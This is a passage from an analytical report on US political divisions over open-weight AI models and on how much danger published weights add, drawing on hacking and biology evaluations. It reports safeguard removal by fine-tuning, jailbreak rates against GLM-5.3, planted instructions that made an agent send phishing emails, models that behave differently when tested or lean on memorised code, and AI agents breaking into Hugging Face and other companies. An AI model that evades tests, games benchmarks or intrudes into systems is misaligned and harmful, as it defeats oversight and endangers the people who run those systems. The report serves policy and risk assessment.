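JD Vance had the same distrust of large firms but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A former venture capitalist, he told a Senate hearing in July 2024, the month Trump chose him as running mate, that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe the terrible dangers of AI and ask for rules. If Congress acted under that pressure, he said, "it's going to be to the advantage of those incumbents". VentureBeat (2024) reported that technology investors and founders welcomed this as support for open-source AI.

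But his remark was about regulation, and he did not mention weights in it. Supporters also circulated the line "The solution is open source", which VentureBeat could not find in the transcript. The line matches a post Vance wrote on X that March, in which he complained of left-wing bias in Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. He favored open models in that post as a way around companies whose politics he disliked.

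Vance accepted some regulation of large companies. He had praised Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, for bringing competition cases against technology firms. Jon Lieber, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* (2024) that Vance was fundamentally opposed to centralised power. On this view, breaking up a dominant company and leaving developers free to publish weights both limit centralised power, while licensing increases it by making the government and the largest firms partners.

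In 2026 Wynton Hall of Breitbart, a news site popular with Trump's supporters, also favoured open weights as a check on concentrated power. The populist split therefore outlasted Vance's time as a senator, even though both sides oppose such power. In the LLaMA letter, Hawley accepted that closed AI could entrench the largest firms but still preferred models that someone could control.

As vice president, Vance has kept to his 2024 argument about incumbents. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign a joint declaration, he criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to *Fortune* (2025). He warned that established firms might use regulation to keep out competitors, and promised a level playing field for "little tech" and large companies alike, *The Daily Signal* reported. That May, he told the *New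 York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might not pause too. Both statements were about AI policy in general, so they show that he remained wary of new rules but not what he would do about a dangerous open model.

The Paris speech suggests where Vance might disagree with Sacks. Vance warned other countries against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said such deals gave those governments a way into a country's information systems. Garbarino and Moolenaar later made much the same argument about Chinese models. Vance's earlier reason for liking open source also applies poorly to those models, because CAISI has found that the leading ones favour the Communist Party's positions. A populist who wants open weights in order to escape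 Silicon Valley's politics would have to retrain a Chinese model or use an American one.

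## How Democrats divide, and why party predicts so little

Within the Biden administration, Lina Khan made an argument similar to JD Vance's claim that AI rules protect incumbents. Khan, whose competition cases Vance had praised, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a July speech to start-up founders, she argued that the largest technology companies had a head start in AI because they controlled the chips, data and skilled people. Open weights, she said, would let smaller firms skip the cost of training a model and protect them from a supplier's sudden price increases.

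She also warned that a company might publish weights to win users and then close its later models, much as the FTC accused Meta of doing with outside apps on Facebook, and that a licence might stop users from competing with the developer. Criminals, she said, were already using AI to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent. The Facebook comparison fits only partly, because a start-up keeps the weights it has already downloaded and loses only the next version. The authorities can punish the crimes she listed after they happen, but punishment would come too late for an attack with biological weapons, which she did not discuss.

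Her agency's approach also suited libertarians. At an FTC meeting a week later, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed with the agency's staff that open weights lower costs and improve privacy. In TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), he favoured the FTC's existing powers over SB 1047, a California bill that he said would create an agency to license open-weight models. He overstated the bill, which covered both open and closed models and required no licences, but it did put heavier duties on developers than anything the federal government had tried.

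### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was a Democratic bill. Its author was Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists four Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. Their developers would have had duties at each stage:

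- Before training, they had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for risks, including the risk that others would alter the model.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release the model.
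- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill's definition of critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. It excluded harms that relied on information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test NTIA applied that summer.

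As with Anthropic's later framework, the release duty was much harder to meet for a developer whose safeguards others could remove, although the bill did not single out published weights. If a violation led to death, injury or damage, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages.

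A company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to retrain a covered model became the developer of the new version and took on responsibility for it. The wording on cheaper changes was unclear. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" omitted copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which is the kind of fine-tuning most people would use to remove safeguards. But the original developer's tests had to consider fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

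### How Wiener amended it

Open-source developers feared that the shutdown requirement would put a kill switch in every model they downloaded. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied that developers needed to be able to shut down only models under their own control, and the final text has the same limit. The complaint still appeared in an August letter to Wiener.

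Bigger changes came on 15 August 2024, when the bill went through the Assembly's appropriations committee. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* lists the main concessions. The attorney general could no longer sue before a catastrophe had occurred over negligent safety practices, though the final text still allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener dropped a planned enforcement agency and the requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model was exempt.

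The last concession protected people who build on open models more than the companies that publish them. A start-up adapting a large Llama model would not have had to file anything, but Meta would still have had to decide whether the model was too dangerous to publish. If it decided wrongly, it could have faced legal action from the attorney general.

### Why Democrats in Congress opposed it

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most detailed case against the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she supported AI safety rules in principle but argued that the field had no standard tests to base them on. She also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes while misinformation and discrimination were already doing harm. On open weights, she warned that if the original developer were held responsible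 for other people's misuse, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". She cited NTIA's advice, then a week old, to monitor open models without restricting them.

Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom against the bill on 15 August. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), remained opposed after the amendments. They argued that the bill would push developers towards closed models and that a model published in another state would reach California anyway. Supporters often said that only a few big firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo warned that those few firms could influence the regulator to protect their own power. David Sacks made much the same charge two years later. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need.

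Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, called the bill ineffective and "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. Public Now reported that she wanted small entrepreneurs and universities to lead in AI instead of large technology companies. Politico suggested that she was thinking of her daughter, who might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told the broadcaster KQED that her opposition had nothing to do with elections.

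The companies' positions on the bill did not match the Democrats' arguments about big business. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its three official backers were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth group Encode Justice. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also lists a district council of ironworkers and the California arm of the progressive group Indivisible as supporters. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it too. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible AI but wanted changes to the bill to protect open-source developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cited Lofgren and Khanna when it urged Newsom to veto the bill.

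### The votes and the veto

Most of the support for SB 1047 in the California legislature came from Democrats. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, according to Open States. In one Senate committee, five Democrats voted yes and the two Republicans did not vote (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). KQED reported that the Assembly's appropriations committee divided along party lines. The full Assembly passed the bill 41–16 (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*). Party was therefore a fair guide to how California legislators voted, but a poor guide to what Democrats outside the legislature thought, including Governor Gavin Newsom, who had to decide whether to sign the bill.

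Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on large models even when they did harmless work. He did not mention open weights. However, a law that addressed his concern about small models would cover more open models than SB 1047 would have, which is a problem for people who defend publishing model weights.

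Lofgren praised the veto and said the issue belonged to the federal government. Newsom had been less willing to defer to Congress, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress failed to act.

### Democrats on Chinese models

Some Democrats are as hawkish on China as Republicans. Representative Ritchie Torres and Senator Gary Peters were among the sponsors of the No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, said that AI controlled by foreign adversaries "poses a direct threat to our national security", AP reported. The bill covers only government use, so a Democrat can support it and still want start-ups to be able to use cheap Chinese models.

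Democrats were more divided about Chinese progress. By April 2026, when the committee held a hearing on distillation, Khanna had become its senior Democrat. The committee's Democrats published *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), in which Chan, of Brookings, agreed that the government should stop large distillation campaigns but argued that these "do not fully explain" China's progress. Chinese laboratories had also published real innovations that American researchers recognised. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same hearing that distillation was the more likely reason China kept so close. Only the two Republican chairmen issued the November report calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

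Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios in July 2026 that cutting off access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open weights more freely than closed models. A ban on federal use would not affect him much unless it extended to research done under federal contracts.

### What Democrats have said since July 2026

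Since Kimi K3 appeared, prominent Democrats have talked more about testing, chips and Trump's donors than about published weights. In July Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland). Such a rule would also cover open models once they were advanced enough. On 13 August Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked for federal tests of Chinese models to be more public. His two positions are compatible, since a published government test puts no liability on a company that releases weights.

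The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace the Republican Mike Johnson as speaker, supports tighter limits on chip sales to China, as Johnson does. Incoming chairs have promised investigations of AI companies, Nvidia and data centres, but have given little indication of whether they would restrict open weights.

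### Agreements across party lines

Democrats have repeatedly found partners on the right, though rarely the same ones from one issue to the next.

| When | Issue | Democrats, and their reason | Republicans or conservatives, and their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Letter to Meta about the leaked LLaMA weights | Blumenthal: criminals would keep a model that nobody controls | Hawley: the same reason, in the same letter |
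| 2024 | Support for open weights | Lina Khan: start-ups need protection from dominant suppliers | Vance: a way around chatbots with a left-wing bias |
| Summer 2024 | Support for SB 1047 | Wiener: the largest developers should test for catastrophic harm | Musk, who was backing Trump: government should regulate AI like other risky products |
| Summer 2024 | Opposition to SB 1047 | Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi: immature science, and harm to small firms | Andreessen Horowitz: developers cannot answer for strangers |
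| June 2025 | Ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies | Krishnamoorthi: a threat to security and government data | Moolenaar: hostile systems do not belong in government |
| July 2026 | Keeping access to Chinese open models | Venkatasubramanian: researchers need models they can study | Sacks: a retrained model is no longer Chinese |
| August 2026 | Blame for the weak response to AI hacking | Wyden and Casar: Trump is beholden to technology billionaires | Bannon and Kremer: the industry is too close to officials |

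Bannon and the Democrats came together over AI break-ins after an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic found that its models had hacked three companies. Rozen and Alper (2026) reported in *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* that technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc, a political committee aligned with him. Bannon wanted "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. Senator Ron Wyden complained that Republicans were blocking state AI laws and attacking Anthropic's limits on how customers could use its models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

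None of the four mentioned open weights. But Wyden's complaint is relevant to them, because a developer can enforce limits like Anthropic's only while it controls the model. An army with a downloaded copy could ignore those limits. This gives Democrats who want AI companies to be able to refuse the government a reason to prefer closed models, while those who fear the companies themselves have a reason to prefer open ones.

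The other recorded votes, 43–0 in a House committee for the bill against distillation and 99–1 in the Senate to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, were on related questions. Polling provides even less evidence. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll measures how much voters care about AI, so politicians can't learn from it whether voters want model weights published.

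### Three explanations

One explanation is that both parties contain people who distrust corporate power and people who worry about security, and these concerns conflict over open weights. Publishing a model's weights takes power from the companies that sell closed models but removes the means of stopping misuse. This fits the 2023 letter, in which Hawley and Blumenthal weighed both concerns and preferred control, and the dispute over SB 1047, in which Lofgren stressed the companies' dominance and Wiener stressed the risk of catastrophe. It also helps explain why the federal ban on Chinese AI attracted both parties, since keeping DeepSeek out of government offices does little to strengthen large American AI companies. But it cannot predict which concern a particular politician will put first. Hawley and Vance both built reputations on hostility to large technology firms, yet they disagreed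 about open models.

Another explanation is financial interest. Thorbecke points out in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* that cloud companies, like chipmakers, gain when more people run open models. For politicians, the equivalent interest is the local economy. Khanna and Lofgren represent Silicon Valley, and Newsom boasted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the local economy doesn't explain why Wiener and Pelosi took opposite sides, since both represented San Francisco.

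Commercial interest is also an imperfect guide to the companies' positions. OpenAI and Google sold closed models and might have gained if SB 1047 had frightened Meta out of publishing, yet they opposed it. The bill would have burdened them as well, which may explain their opposition, but then commercial interest is compatible with either position. Campaign donations are weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $12 million after Trump's second inauguration. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly sought limits on Chinese models, while Andreessen Horowitz signed the industry letter defending open weights. The donations help explain why both got a hearing, but not which of them would prevail.

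The last explanation is that China overrides other loyalties. It explains the unanimous vote on distillation well, along with Johnson and Jeffries agreeing about chips. It doesn't explain the main dispute over Chinese open weights, which is whether American companies and researchers may run them. Sacks and Venkatasubramanian want them to, and the administration itself dropped its plans for restrictions after American companies objected. Nor has Trump's administration always put rivalry with China ahead of business. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Huang. China unites the parties most easily when a measure costs American firms little, or when a foreign actor is clearly to blame for the harm.

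Party still affects whom politicians blame. Republicans attacked Biden's reporting rules in 2024 as a burden on innovation, and Democrats attacked Trump's voluntary tests in 2026 as a gift to donors. Party may also come to matter more to the balance between state and federal law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Frontier Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without him. The existing bill would cover very large developers whether or not they publish weights, so Democrats who opposed SB 1047 will have to decide whether they objected to the rule itself or to a state imposing it.

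## How much danger published weights add

Rules like SB 1047 and the Frontier Act are justified only if they prevent harm that attackers could not cause without the models they cover. If an attacker can get the same help from a closed model, a search engine or an older open model, withholding a new model's weights protects nobody. Testers therefore need to measure a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what these alternatives already pose.

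### How to measure the added danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk, and NTIA built its advice on the same idea that July. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference on open AI, lists the method's six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what harm, and how.
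2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the published weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Under this method, the begging note that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited against LLaMA in 2023 is weak evidence of added danger. A note written by LLaMA has to get past the same email filters and wary relatives as one written by a fraudster. The senators gave no evidence that LLaMA would make such fraud more common or more successful. It might, if one person could use it to send thousands of convincing personal notes a day, but someone would have to measure that.

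How much danger a release appears to add depends heavily on what a tester compares it with. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones and with technology that existed before either. Attackers will use the best tool they can get, so a closed model counts as an alternative only to the extent that it would help them. A closed model that refuses their requests and reports them to the police is a poor substitute for an equally capable open model, but one they can easily trick is nearly as good.

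In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. They thought people disagreed partly because earlier studies had each covered only some of the steps in assessing that risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. A comparison made at release can also go out of date as users fine-tune the model, and it may be misleading from the start because some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

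### Biology

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had its own researchers simulate an attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, which the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating a threat and had the model practise them with a web browser, reinforcing whatever behaviour scored well. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

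Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological ability of open models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, though it did not release the altered versions.

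This is a demanding test because the researchers removed safeguards and also used training tools that few attackers have. They therefore probably overestimated what an ordinary criminal could have done with gpt-oss at the time. But the company was judging its own product, and its computer-based tests could not show whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory, where Frank and other defenders of publication think most attackers would fail.

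The comparison with other open models has another weakness. If every developer measures its release against the strongest open model already online, each increase in danger looks small, but a year of small increases can carry open models past a level that nobody would have approved in one jump. OpenAI guards against this by also comparing its model with o3 and with a fixed danger level.

The results also describe a model that others have since overtaken. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released that June, and found it a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI (2026) found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. An attacker would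 find GLM-5.2 more useful than gpt-oss, but neither evaluation measured how much closer its answers would bring anyone to a weapon.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training text and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtered models probably resisted longer because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a little further training can bring it out, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

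The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering hinders attackers who lack the right documents more than those who already have them. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a model that size might infer some of the removed information from its other scientific knowledge.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of the model's hacking ability remained. Related research on modular training by AE Studio and Anthropic, which Amodei cited in July, aims to confine risky knowledge to a separate part of the model, so that a developer could leave that part out of the published file. No one has yet shown that this would withstand a determined attacker in a model of frontier size.

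Closed models give some protection even when their safeguards fail, because the developer can see what people ask. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The case shows that closed models attract such misuse too. But if the same people had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests, and no one knows how many such attempts there have been.

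### Hacking: the government's tests

Testers can measure hacking more directly than biology, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, the best American model solved 20 to 80 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the two countries' models scored about the same on scientific knowledge.

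CAISI also tested how vulnerable models are to planted instructions, a weakness CNAS warns about. In a simulation, planted instructions got an agent running on DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails 48 per cent of the time, but never succeeded with GPT-5. Publishing the weights does not cause this weakness, since customers of DeepSeek's paid service would face it too.

By the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It also tested GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

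UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 through the same simulation. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it was given access to the network. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no consequences for setting off alarms.

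K3's main weakness was in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software's makers never intended. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards full control of the target, using 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never reached full control, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep had told SC Media in July that an open model could match closed ones at spotting a flaw, but that Mythos stood out for turning a flaw into a working exploit, which open models could not yet do.

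### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American models.

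Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for the Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On an internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. The company also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws and asked it to combine them into one attack. It succeeded after eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time and $20.40 of computing.

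Z.ai's two weeks of safety work made little difference. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude's. Within days of the release, several developers had posted versions that rarely refused anything. Anthropic's altered copy kept roughly the same general scientific ability, so an attacker who removes the safeguards loses little capability.

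Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants the law to require testing of models like GLM-5.3, so its findings need outside support. CAISI's assessment broadly matches them. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular's report also shows that open models still lagged far behind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

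In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, and Irregular found that it had memorised much of the original code. Recalled code played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change, but that would not help it find a flaw that has been in the program from the start. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably inflates all the models' scores more than it distorts the comparison between them.

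GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of an open release that added danger. Before August, someone who wanted a model to write full exploits could try open models, which mostly failed, or closed models, which usually refused and whose owners monitored their use. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards in June, but Anthropic then blocked their method for every user. Z.ai cannot do that for copies of GLM-5.3. The model probably helps criminals with moderate skills and little money the most, since the intelligence services of large countries already employ people who write exploits.

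Low prices add to the danger because they let an attacker try more targets. One run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November the testing company Vals reported a similar difference, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals's simulated attacks cost $17 to $46 each with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for Daybreak, the OpenAI hacking model that only trusted partners can use.

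### How far open models lag

Defenders who can use the best closed models have time to find and fix the weaknesses those models can exploit before open models catch up. AISI called this period preparation time. Recent estimates of its length range from three to seven months.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
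| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | September 2026 | Hacking: GLM-5.3 with the American frontier | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking: GLM-5.3 with closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 2026 | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models open to the public | About 3 months |

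Raschka's figure differs from Barry's October figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, mostly because they measure different things. Raschka compared general ability, and only with closed models that anyone can use. Barry looked at hacking, where the closed companies had just pulled ahead. AISI counted the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had ever seen. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, but that would still mean two closed models were ahead. An open model can be close to the frontier at most work and much further behind at breaking into computers. This is probably true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot deliberately held back part of its hacking ability.

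CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is four months behind the leading models, and Barry estimates six or seven. If both count back from its release in August, CAISI's estimate puts it level with the models of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and Barry's puts it level with those of January or February, before either came out. So they disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with the April jump. Anthropic's exploit tests suggest that it has in one important skill. Irregular's attack scenarios, which require a long series of steps to go right, suggest that it is still behind in others, so an average will depend on how much weight each skill gets.

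The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so public tests may understate the lag. AISI's estimate may overstate it, because its testers did not try to get the best performance out of the open models. Any estimate soon goes out of date, because the lag shrinks whenever a strong open model appears and then grows until the next one.

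### Five months to patch

The release of Mythos Preview shows how defenders can use the time before another developer publishes weights. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at around 28 August, a little under five months later.

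Participants used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already fixed 22 flaws with the help of Opus 4.6. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it found 271 more and fixed them all in a single release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. GLM-5.3 could not have been used to exploit any flaw that the software's makers had fixed, provided that users had installed the fix.

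That condition is hard to meet. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made flaws easy to find and that deploying the fixes is now the slow part. Updating a power company's control systems may require a site visit or a staged rollout to avoid an outage, and some critical systems run software so old that fixes to current versions don't help them. Mozilla's five-month head start is therefore much shorter for a hospital, which isn't protected until it installs the update.

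Security fixes can even help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that its researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and got working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after writing them, which would also protect users against attacks that use closed models.

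On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardened network of a simulated research company, where AISI had planted no route for an attacker. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but called it a significant step up. If the lags in the table hold, an open model with similar ability will appear in the first half of 2027. jyn, writing in September, expected one within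 a year.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and the South Korean banks

Each side of this argument often cites an incident from 2026. Applying the six steps to these two incidents shows that neither settles much.

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. Private weights also hampered the response, because Claude's safeguards misclassified the defenders' analysis as an attempt to write an exploit, so the staff had to use a Z.ai model.

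Supporters of open weights are right to count this as a benefit, but its size, like that of a risk, depends on what would have happened without the open model. The staff could have analysed the code by hand, or asked Anthropic or OpenAI for the kind of access they give vetted defenders. Either would have taken time, and the second might have meant sending sensitive data to another company. So the open model made the defence faster and more private, which matters a good deal in an emergency. Closed developers could remove much of this advantage by approving defenders before they need help, though that would be harder to do for every small company that might be attacked.

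The South Korean bank breaches, which House Republicans cite as a warning, come closest to a documented harm from an open-weight model. The attacker's hacking tool reportedly ran on a DeepSeek model. Other open models were better at hacking by then, and the attacker may have chosen DeepSeek's because it was cheap or came built into the tool.

Investigators would need facts missing from the reports to judge how much the model added. The attacker may have run downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's own service, which the company could have cut off. The banks may have had old, known flaws that ordinary hacking tools would have found. A closed model might have refused the work, or might have done it for someone who described it as a security test. Officials would learn more about marginal risk from a public account of which model the attacker ran, on whose computers, and what the model did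 at each stage than from another benchmark score.

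## What US law can reach once weights are public

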